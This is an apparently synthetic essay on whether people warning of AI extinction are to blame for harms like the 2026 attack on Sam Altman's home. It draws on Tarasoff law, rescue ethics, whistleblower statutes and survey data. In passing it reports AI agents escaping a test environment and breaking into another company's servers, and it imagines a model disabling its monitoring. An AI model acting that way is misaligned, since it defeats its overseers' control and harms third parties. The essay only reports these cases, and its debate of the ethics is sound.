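# When warning of an AI catastrophe becomes blameworthy: the duty to warn and the harm that warnings can do

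## The question, the warners and the April 2026 attack

A duty to warn is a moral or legal obligation to tell people about a danger they face and may not know about. Many people who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may well kill or disempower humanity believe they have this duty, and they publish their fears in books, open letters, interviews and essays. Critics object that these publications also do harm. A frightened reader may turn to violence or lose hope, and a company or government that learns how powerful the technology could become may hurry to build it first. On this view, the people who give the warnings share the blame for what follows. The dispute draws on moral philosophy, the law of speech and negligence, and research into how audiences respond to frightening messages. It became much more intense in April 2026, after an attack on the head of the best-known AI company.

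### The attack and the court case

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set an exterior gate on fire but hurt nobody. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to the Associated Press article *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), he was carrying a document that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction" and contained threats against Altman.

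The state charges comprise eleven counts, including attempted arson, attempted criminal threats and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house (SF District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). Federal prosecutors added charges of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The state charges alone carry between 19 years and life in prison.

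Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. A week later a judge refused to release him before trial, Courthouse News reported in *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. The judge cited the long planning that prosecutors allege, but acknowledged that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill. The defence described him as a community college student who worked at a pizzeria, had no criminal record and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February.

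His mental health came up again at a hearing on 8 July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, a procedure that sends a defendant to treatment instead of prosecution. His public defender said that he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now. The judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. The prosecution's account was still an allegation, and the defence called it a "false narrative".

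The accused had some contact with two campaign groups. About two years earlier, he had joined the public Discord server of PauseAI, which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. PauseAI counted 34 messages from him and found no explicit call to violence, though it had flagged one message as ambiguous. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, quotes a post from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a separate group that blockades and pickets AI companies, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he posted nothing more after a moderator answered yes.

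### Accusations and replies

Within two days, prominent people in government and the technology industry were blaming those who had warned of extinction. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a technology investor, wrote that the "doomers", a dismissive name for people who expect an AI catastrophe, should look at "what they have helped incite" (*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In another post, he called the attack the "logical outcome" of the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

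Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was less direct. He said some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that ideas of that kind "do have consequences". Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reports that Lehane was complaining about people who promise that AI will bring everyone a life of leisure, as well as about talk of extinction. He also said that his own industry had explained the benefits poorly.

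The fullest version of the accusation came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes a newsletter against what she calls AI panic. She granted that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, never advocates violence, but objected that Elmore and others keep "raising the stakes about doom", and that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young and anxious followers even if no one calls for violence. If Yudkowsky and others go on insisting that extinction is imminent, she told Goldman, "it should not be surprising when someone is driven to extreme action". As an earlier sign, she pointed to November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers reported to the police that a cofounder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices.

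The investor Marc Andreessen went further than any of them. According to The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026), he held that people who preach an apocalyptic cult are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence. The same roundup reports narrower complaints from Dean Ball and Andrew Critch. Ball thought that leading pause advocates' condemnations of violence read like the disclaimers that accompany financial tips, and he objected to campaigners who call people like him murderers and traitors. Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued that activism by non-experts now adds little because experts are already speaking publicly about the risks, while the harm it does through violent outbreaks has become high.

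The campaigners condemned the attack at once. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) rejected "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" and disputed the description of the suspect as one of its activists. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told CNN, in a report that KRDO carried, that the group exists to give worried people a peaceful and democratic way to act. Elmore said people were smearing her organisation with a connection that hardly existed. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and is PauseAI's largest single funder. His *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". Stop AI said it had always been nonviolent and had removed the cofounder in 2025.

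Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, took a position between the two camps. He thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack, but said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

Within hours, Altman published a blog post saying that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Several journalists found the request odd coming from him. In Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, Casey Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, reviewed Altman's past statements. In 2015 Altman had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of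 humanity". In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project. If the threat is as great as Altman once said, Newton asked, shouldn't we expect people to (non-violently) "freak out"? Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* was harsher, describing the executives' warnings as a sales tactic as much as an earnest prediction.

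### Who warns

Newton's reply is awkward for anyone who sees the warners as a fringe, because they include the heads of the leading AI companies. Campaigners are the most visible warners. In March 2026, members of Stop AI joined a San Francisco protest called "Stop the AI Race". But the company heads have been issuing warnings for just as long. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed the 2023 statement. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay on the risks of AI in which he wrote, "Humanity needs to wake up." Altman said on the day of the attack that the fear is justified.

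Even those who ask for calmer language now say AI needs firm control. Five months after his comments on irresponsible talk, Lehane (2026) announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. This call for regulation is much milder than a warning of extinction, but it suggests how hard it has become to discuss AI policy without mentioning danger.

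A campaigner who warns of an AI catastrophe can do little about the danger except talk about it. The head of an AI company is helping to create the danger, and may also gain if the public comes to believe that the product is immensely powerful, which is the suspicion behind Gizmodo's remark about sales. Insincere warnings are easy to condemn, so the difficult cases are those in which the speaker believes the warning.

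### Estimates, warnings and misuse

An estimate of catastrophe is the probability that someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. People in the field often call it p(doom). Estimates range widely, even among experts. A warning is a public statement that a danger exists, made so that others can act on it. The two often come together, but either can occur alone. A researcher who writes "10 per cent" in an anonymous survey has given an estimate but not a warning. The 2023 statement and Amodei's sentence about waking up are warnings without a number.

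A listener can't learn from a probability estimate alone how much time is left, what they could do about the danger, or whose fault it is. A warning usually adds some of this, and the critics of April 2026 often objected to what it added. Ball, for instance, objected to the certainty with which people argue that AI will cause extinction and to the names that some campaigners call their opponents. Someone could publish a high estimate without expressing that certainty or insulting anyone.

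Harm is foreseeable when a reasonable person in the speaker's position would see it as a real possibility, whether or not the speaker did. The harm need not be likely. A shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor unmarked can foresee a fall, even though most customers will cross safely. A warning is misused when someone else uses it harmfully, in a way the warner neither asked for nor wanted. Suppose a locksmith announces that a hard knock opens a popular lock. Most owners will replace theirs, but a burglar may look for those who have not, and a resulting burglary would be a misuse of the warning that the locksmith could easily have foreseen.

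Incitement is different, because in the strict sense it means urging others to commit a wrong. People also use the word loosely for stirring up anger or fear. Krishnan's phrase "helped incite" could have either meaning, and the two are very different accusations.

### Cause, wrong and blame

Causing harm, acting wrongly and deserving blame are separate matters. If a neighbour truthfully tells you that the main road has flooded, and you take the back road and hit a deer, the warning helped cause the accident, but the neighbour did nothing wrong. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle has done the wrong thing but does not deserve blame. Someone who drives home drunk and meets nobody on the road has harmed no one but still deserves blame.

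Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, applies a distinction of this kind to the April argument. He thinks speakers are obviously not morally responsible when their words provoke others to do things the speakers never espoused. But he also thinks it is legitimate to argue that certain kinds of speech make terrible acts more likely, and he says some lawful speech deserves moral condemnation. These claims are compatible only if blame for speaking is separate from blame for the attack. Andreessen holds the preachers responsible for what their followers do, including the attack. Critch criticizes the speaking itself, which he thinks does more harm than good, and he could be right even if the attacker alone is responsible for the attack.

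Blame also comes in degrees. The Model Penal Code sets out four: intention (which it calls "purpose"), knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The American Law Institute published the Code in 1962 as a template for criminal law, and many US states have drawn on it. A dinner party can illustrate all four degrees.

- Intention: the cook puts peanuts in the sauce because he wants an allergic guest to fall ill.
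- Knowledge: the cook bears the guest no ill will, but is practically certain that the sauce will make her ill and serves it anyway, because there is no time to make another.
- Recklessness: the cook remembers that someone at the table mentioned an allergy, realises that the sauce may be dangerous, and serves it without asking.
- Negligence: the cook is feeding a table of strangers and never thinks about allergies, though any careful host would.

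Taking a risk is reckless or negligent only if the risk is unjustified. A surgeon may know that one patient in a hundred will die of a certain operation, and so be practically certain that some patients will die of it over a long career. The surgeon is still not reckless if the operation is worth the risk to those who undergo it. Similarly, someone who addresses millions of people may be fairly sure that somebody will make bad use of the words, but have no reason to suspect any particular listener.

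A sincere warner who urges no violence does not intend any. Weiss-Blatt's claim that violence "should not be surprising" must therefore be a charge of a lesser fault, either recklessness if the warners saw the danger of violence or negligence if they failed to see it. Since April 2026 it has been hard for anyone in the field to claim they never thought of this danger, and Covarrubias, speaking for an organisation that wants more people to work on AI risks, has openly acknowledged it. For an informed warner, the remaining dispute is mostly about whether the risk of violence is justified. May someone who sincerely believes an AI catastrophe is a danger, urges no violence, and expects that some listener will misuse the warning still be to blame for publishing it?

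## Where a duty to warn comes from and what it requires

US law imposes no general duty to warn strangers. Under the common law, which judges have built up case by case, a bystander may watch someone walk towards a hidden cliff edge and say nothing. Courts and philosophers have found exceptions. A person may owe a warning if they have a special relationship with the dangerous party or the likely victim, if they created the danger, or if a few words would prevent a disaster with little sacrifice. All three grounds are hard to apply to an AI catastrophe, and they bind different people.

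### The Tarasoff case

The leading case on special relationships began at the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1968 Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student, met Tatiana Tarasoff at a folk dancing class. She did not return his interest, and he began to stalk her. The following summer, while she was in Brazil, he entered therapy with Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university hospital.

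According to the complaint Tarasoff's parents later filed, Poddar told Moore in August 1969 that he was going to kill a girl when she came home. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out who she was. Moore decided that Poddar should be in a mental hospital and wrote to the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar but thought he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, ordered all copies and Moore's notes destroyed, and ruled out any further attempt to detain Poddar. Nobody told Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded Tarasoff's brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and killed her on 27 October, soon after she returned.

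The parents sued the university, the therapists and the police. A trial court dismissed the case, but the California Supreme Court revived it in 1974, ruling that a therapist who has reason to believe a patient may harm someone must warn the potential victim. Psychiatrists were alarmed, according to the law review note *Tarasoff and the Psychotherapist's Duty to Warn*, and the court heard the case again. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the majority replaced the duty to warn with a broader duty to protect. A therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger to another person, or who should conclude this by the profession's standards, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Warning the victim is one way to do this. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, a later review of the law, also mentions hospitalizing the patient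 and notifying the authorities.

The court called foreseeability the most important consideration in deciding who owes care to whom, but it did not rest its ruling on foreseeability alone. When avoiding harm means controlling another person's conduct or warning about it, the common law has traditionally also required a special relationship. The therapists had one with Poddar, their patient, so they had to act on what they knew. The police had none with him or with Tarasoff, so they owed her no warning, even though Moore had written to them about the danger and they had much the same information as the therapists.

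The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and tend to overpredict it. The majority replied that it required only ordinary professional skill, and that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that others might save. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because Moore had allegedly predicted the killing. He wrote that the court would enter "the wonderland of clairvoyance" if it held therapists liable for failing to predict violence they ought to have predicted.

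The majority also declined to say that a therapist must know who the victim is before any duty arises, since "a moment's reflection" may sometimes be enough to identify her. Four years later, the same court limited the duty more strictly in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened any particular child. It also doubted that repeated general warnings about released offenders would protect anyone.

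The nearest equivalent to Moore in the AI industry is probably an outside evaluator. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Such an evaluator learns things in confidence, has the expertise to recognise a danger, and has a professional relationship with the company that poses it. But Poddar threatened one woman, who could have been reached by telephone. An evaluator who feared for all of humanity would be closer to the county in *Thompson*, and a court following that case would find no duty to warn any particular person. The 1976 idea of reasonable protective steps fits better, because an evaluator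 can go to the company's board or to a regulator.

### Could a duty to warn cost lives?

Justice William Clark dissented in both rulings. He thought that therapy depends on confidentiality, which persuades people to seek treatment, lets them speak openly once they are there, and sustains the trust through which treatment works. If therapists had to report threats, some potentially violent people who would have responded to treatment would stay away or keep quiet. Clark also expected nervous therapists to lock up harmless patients. He cited 989 patients whom psychiatrists had considered too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a Supreme Court decision forced their transfer to such hospitals, only seven did or threatened anything in the next year serious enough to send them back. He concluded that the new duty was certain to produce "a net increase in violence".

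The majority thought this prediction was speculative. It pointed out that psychiatrists had made a similar prediction before an earlier ruling on confidentiality, and that therapy in California had apparently not suffered afterward.

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested Clark's prediction against homicide statistics. States had responded to Tarasoff in different ways and at different times. By 2012, 33 imposed a duty to warn or protect, 11 only permitted therapists to break confidentiality, and 6 gave no clear guidance. Edwards used a fixed-effects model to remove the effect of lasting differences between states. The model mainly compares each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed, using states whose laws did not change at that time to estimate what might have happened otherwise. Edwards found that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5 per cent. If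 that rate is per 100,000 residents, as is usual, a state of ten million would have about 40 more killings a year.

This is a large effect, and there are reasons to doubt it. A state may adopt a duty to warn after a notorious killing, when violence there is already rising for other reasons. A fixed-effects model does not remove such a local trend. Edwards reports that the result held up under changes to the model and in falsification tests, which look for effects where there should be none. But the estimate may have changed considerably before publication. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010), a hostile blog post about an early draft, gave nearly double the final figure.

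The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The United States had more than 20,000 homicides a year in the early 1990s, so a 5 per cent rise in every state would have meant over a thousand extra deaths a year. Yet therapists seem to have rarely issued formal warnings. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* examined 229 notifications from 1987 to 1989, and psychologists made only three of them. If the laws do cause killings, it must be mostly because people never enter treatment or hide their violent thoughts, as Clark predicted. That is possible, because therapists commonly tell new patients about the limits of confidentiality, but one study is not enough to establish it.

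Even if Edwards is right, the finding applies only partly to AI. Clark's argument is that people react badly when a warning might expose their secrets. In an AI company, engineers might stop writing down their doubts, or managers might stop commissioning awkward tests, because an outsider may later read the results. The study has no bearing on whether an alarming public statement drives a listener to violence. But it suggests that legislators should consider how a duty to warn will affect the supply of information before they impose one.

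### Having made the danger

Someone who creates a danger has a stronger obligation to warn about it than a bystander does. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs, a person whose act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm, even if the risk becomes apparent only afterwards. The California Supreme Court considered whether this rule could apply to the police officers who had released Poddar, but found no facts in the record to support such a claim.

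The rule matters most for products. A manufacturer must give reasonable warnings about foreseeable risks when those warnings would make the product safer, and an injured customer can sue if it fails to. Two limits are important for AI. Manufacturers generally need not warn about obvious dangers, such as the sharpness of a knife. And a warning does not excuse a bad design. If a company could reasonably fit a guard to a saw, it cannot print a warning instead.

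Too many warnings can also defeat their purpose. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a construction worker burned by leaking propane argued that the labels on the gas cylinders should have said more. A federal appeals court disagreed. It reasoned that a label covering every possible accident takes longer to read and that each extra item weakens the others, even though the one missing sentence always looks easy to add after an accident. Manufacturers still have an incentive to add such items, because printing them costs less than a lawsuit.

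The heads of AI companies clearly fall under this ground, because they are building systems that they say may be catastrophic and they know more than almost anyone else about how those systems behave. If Altman and Amodei believe what they have written about the risks, they owe the public a warning. They also owe more than that. As with the saw, announcing that AI may end humanity does not entitle a company head to keep building it unsafely.

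Repetition is also a problem. If every essay and product launch vaguely mentions extinction, readers may stop noticing, and a warning based on a specific finding about a specific model will have to compete with all the general warnings. A company might even prefer vague warnings because they commit it to nothing.

Lawsuits can do little to enforce the duty, since after human extinction nobody would be left to bring one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, turns part of the duty into a rule that applies before any disaster. It covers developers of the most powerful models. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours, according to the National Law Review. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their catastrophic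 risk assessments every three months, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The summaries go to officials who could act on them, much as a drug company ordinarily warns the prescribing doctor rather than each patient.

### Easy rescue

Most people who warn about AI have no special relationship with an AI company and did not help build the technology, so any duty they have to warn must come from what they know and what they could prevent.

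The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument for such a duty in the 1972 essay *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. Someone walks past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin the passer-by's clothes, but it would plainly be wrong to walk on. Singer explains this with the principle that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A weaker version excuses us if we would have to sacrifice anything morally significant at all. The victim's distance and the number of other people who could help don't matter in either version.

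T. M. Scanlon defended a more limited rescue principle in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which says it is wrong not to prevent something very bad if you can do so by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice. He thinks an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A drowning person could reasonably reject a principle that let bystanders refuse to help in order to save their own clothes. Scanlon also thinks it is wrong to withhold information out of mere indifference when it would greatly help someone.

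Singer's and Scanlon's principles can give different answers when a warning is costly. In 2024 an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, left the company and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. Singer's stronger principle would probably have required him to refuse, if he thought his freedom to speak could help to avert a catastrophe. Under Scanlon's principle he probably did more than his duty, because few people would call $2 million a moderate sacrifice.

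A larger difficulty for both is that a public warning differs from rescuing the child in the pond. Wading in almost certainly saves the child, while a warning saves nobody unless other people act on it. The rescuer also ruins only their own clothes, whereas a warning may hurt people who never agreed to the risk, as the attack on Altman's home could have done. Singer's formula covers this, since harm to a third party can be of "comparable moral importance". Scanlon's formula, read literally, mentions only the rescuer's sacrifice, so a defender of it would have to count harm to bystanders separately. Under either formula, accepting a duty of easy rescue does not answer critics who say that AI warnings do more harm than good, because they deny that warning is an easy rescue.

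Germany and France punish people who fail to give easy help in an emergency. American courts have been reluctant to impose such a duty, although the Tarasoff majority called the rule against a general duty morally questionable. The majority quoted the legal scholar William Prosser, who said the rule survives partly because it is difficult to write a workable law for cases in which fifty people might fail to rescue someone. Many thousands of people know the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, so a legal duty to warn about it would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

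### Who has to warn, and how strongly

The duty to warn falls most heavily on company heads, who created the danger and control the best information about it. Their senior engineers also helped create the danger and control some of that information, but to a lesser degree. Outside researchers usually have only the duty of rescue, but it can be strong if they have discovered something nobody else knows. Campaigners mostly pass on what others have found. That can be valuable when they reach people who haven't heard it, but their duty weakens as the message spreads, because a duty to warn concerns dangers that people may not know about. Critch complains that campaigning adds little now that experts speak publicly, which amounts to saying that the message has already spread far enough to weaken the duty.

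Uncertainty weakens the duty less than one might expect. The Tarasoff majority required action on predictions that it admitted were often wrong, and it asked whether anyone would excuse a therapist who kept quiet about a patient's plan to assassinate the President merely because such plans usually come to nothing. A formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 makes the reasoning more exact. A person is negligent for failing to take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

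B < P × L

A warning rarely removes the whole danger, so P should be replaced by the amount by which the warning lowers it. Suppose that briefing a regulator would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which easily justifies an afternoon's work. But by the same arithmetic, a speech that raised the chance by one in a million, for instance by persuading a government to race ahead with AI, would be as bad as killing 8,000 people. The enormous stakes make it important to warn well, but a warner can't infer from them which warnings will help.

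The fact that everyone is a potential victim does not settle whether there is a duty to warn. *Thompson* suggests that a threat to an unspecified member of the public creates no legal duty of the Tarasoff kind, but someone who has poisoned a town's water supply must still warn people, even if there are too many victims to name. When a danger is this widespread, the hard part is choosing whom to tell. Most people cannot do anything about AI directly. A nurse in Lagos cannot change how a laboratory in San Francisco trains its models, and frightening information can do harm, as it sometimes does in medicine.

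People may be entitled to know about a risk that others impose on them even if they cannot prevent it, just as a patient may want to hear about an incurable illness. People who cannot act alone can also act together as voters. In September 2026 an AI researcher named Coxon left Anthropic and posted a resignation letter warning about AI. It drew more than 100 million views within days and united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) also connected growing demands for regulation with warnings of extinction from two Anthropic researchers. A private letter to the same senators might have gone unread. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted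 to "act with urgency", but legislators who panic may not act well.

### Employees and the right to warn

Employees are in the hardest position because they often have the most useful information but the least freedom to share it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the signatories' complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

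The letter, which argued for a right to warn, asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. It also asked them not to punish employees who, as a last resort after other routes have failed, make confidential information about risks public.

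SB 53 grants part of what the signatories wanted. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes, and an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. But the protection has narrow limits:

- It covers employees whose work involves risk assessment, safety management or incident response, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). Coxon, who worked on the early training of models, might well have fallen outside it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group.
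- Apart from violations of the act itself, the danger must be catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. METR (2026) lists the routes that count, among them loss of control over an AI system.
- The employee must take the concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone suitable inside the company. The act does not extend the same protection to an interview or a post on social media.

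AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful AI models. In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that includes whistleblower protections, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the law underlying the code.

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would bar private companies from punishing staff for reporting a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or public health or safety, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this standard to California's catastrophic threshold. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence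 bill. But AI legislation has moved slowly. By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

A dispute at OpenAI that autumn shows how easily sharing a concern can become a breach of confidence. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reports. The public facts do not show who is right.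 *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece, sides with the researchers and argues that companies which police themselves will share only what suits them.

Employees may also doubt that the official channels work. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which every respondent from a leading AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. If that is correct, the law protects disclosures to people whom employees do not expect to respond, while anyone who follows Coxon's route does so at their own risk.

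### What a warner must say, and to whom

The Tarasoff majority wrote that a therapist should reveal a patient's confidence only where this is necessary to avert danger, and should do so "discreetly". Disclosure is meant to protect the victim, so the warning has to reach someone who can do that. For AI, this might be a company's board, a regulator, a legislator or another laboratory using the same flawed technique. If they already know and will not act, the public may be the only audience left that can make them act.

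The audience also needs to know what the warner has seen and how strongly it supports the conclusion. Suppose an engineer finds that a new model disabled its monitoring in three of a hundred trials. She should report the three trials, their conditions and any innocent explanation she could not rule out. If she also believes that such models will probably kill everyone, she may say so, but she should make clear that this is a judgement based on much more than her experiment. A regulator can do much more with a test result, which it can check and act on by ordering a delay, than with an engineer's fear, however sincere.

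Beyond that, the duty leaves her a lot of choice. It does not require her to put a number in a headline, repeat it every week or call her former colleagues murderers. She may have good reasons to campaign as well, and free speech gives her the right to. But the duty to warn justifies only what the warning needed, so she must justify any further publicity on other grounds.

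## How a warning can lead to harm, and the evidence for each route

Anyone who says more than the duty to warn requires needs to know what harms the extra publicity might cause. Critics have described five such harms. Warnings might provoke violence, speed up the race to build AI, drive people to despair, or distract them from the damage AI does now. They might also add to the text from which AI systems learn that AI turns against people. The evidence for the five differs greatly in kind and quality.

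### Violence

For a warning to lead to an attack, a listener must believe that AI will kill everyone, blame particular people, conclude that lawful action is useless, and be willing to hurt somebody. Most listeners don't get that far. If one does, the victims may be executives, researchers, or their families and guards.

The most direct statistical evidence comes from a 2026 article in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence*. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an analysis for GNET, a research network on online extremism, reports that the article found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among US adults. In studies of this kind, "robust" usually means that the association holds when researchers change the statistical model or control for other factors, but it can still be small.

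An association also cannot show that fear causes support for violence. People who already favour violence may be drawn to frightening stories, or something else may produce both attitudes. Loneliness is an obvious candidate. DC Journal describes research in which lonely people and people with anti-establishment attitudes took a darker view of technology. Maese and Ritter's *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* found that views on political violence are also associated with social isolation in Gallup's data. Age is another candidate, since the same Gallup survey found that young adults were the most likely to say violence is sometimes acceptable, and many young people are especially worried or angry about AI.

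"Fear of technology" also covers much more than extinction. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh in the 2026 edition of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. A Pew survey that Northeastern University cites found that 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades. A person could therefore score high on fear of technology without ever reading a warning about human extinction.

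Fear of extinction is also common. A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026 found that about two thirds of Americans see at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 per cent are "almost certain" that it could (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac University poll later that month, 73 per cent said they were concerned about a threat to human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

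Seventeen per cent of US adults is about 45 million people. If ten of them a year attacked someone because of this belief, the rate would be roughly one in 4.5 million. Nobody knows the true number of attacks. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, points out that researchers have not yet built a comprehensive database of anti-technology violence, and that existing databases often misclassify it. But violence would still be an extremely rare response unless the true number were thousands of times higher than ten. Even at such a low rate, warnings that reach tens of millions of people may lead to an attack.

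Support for political violence also fell in 2026 while fear of AI was high and, among some groups, rising, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of contagion predicts. Researchers at the University of California, Davis have surveyed the same large panel of Americans every year since 2022. *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025* reports that the share who thought violence usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political objectives rose from 32.3 per cent in 2024 to 35.6 per cent in 2025. *Political Violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, reports that support had decreased by the next survey, in mid-2026. Dolan (2026), in *Support for political violence drops across the board*, likewise reports that willingness to do physical harm fell across the ideological spectrum before the midterm elections. YouGov's *Liberals are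 increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent now, while concern among conservatives barely changed.

National averages make it unlikely that fear of AI is pushing the public at large towards violence, though they can't rule out an effect on a few hundred isolated people. The surveys also measure opinions, and holding an opinion is far from acting on it. In the 2022 UC Davis data, fewer than 3 per cent of respondents were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political ends (Pear, in *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*). Ordinary polls may also overstate support for violence. When researchers at Ohio State University used AI to ask follow-up questions, they found far less support than those polls had (Ohio State University's IDEA, *Do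 Americans Really Support Political Violence?*, 2025).

#### Anger and being ignored

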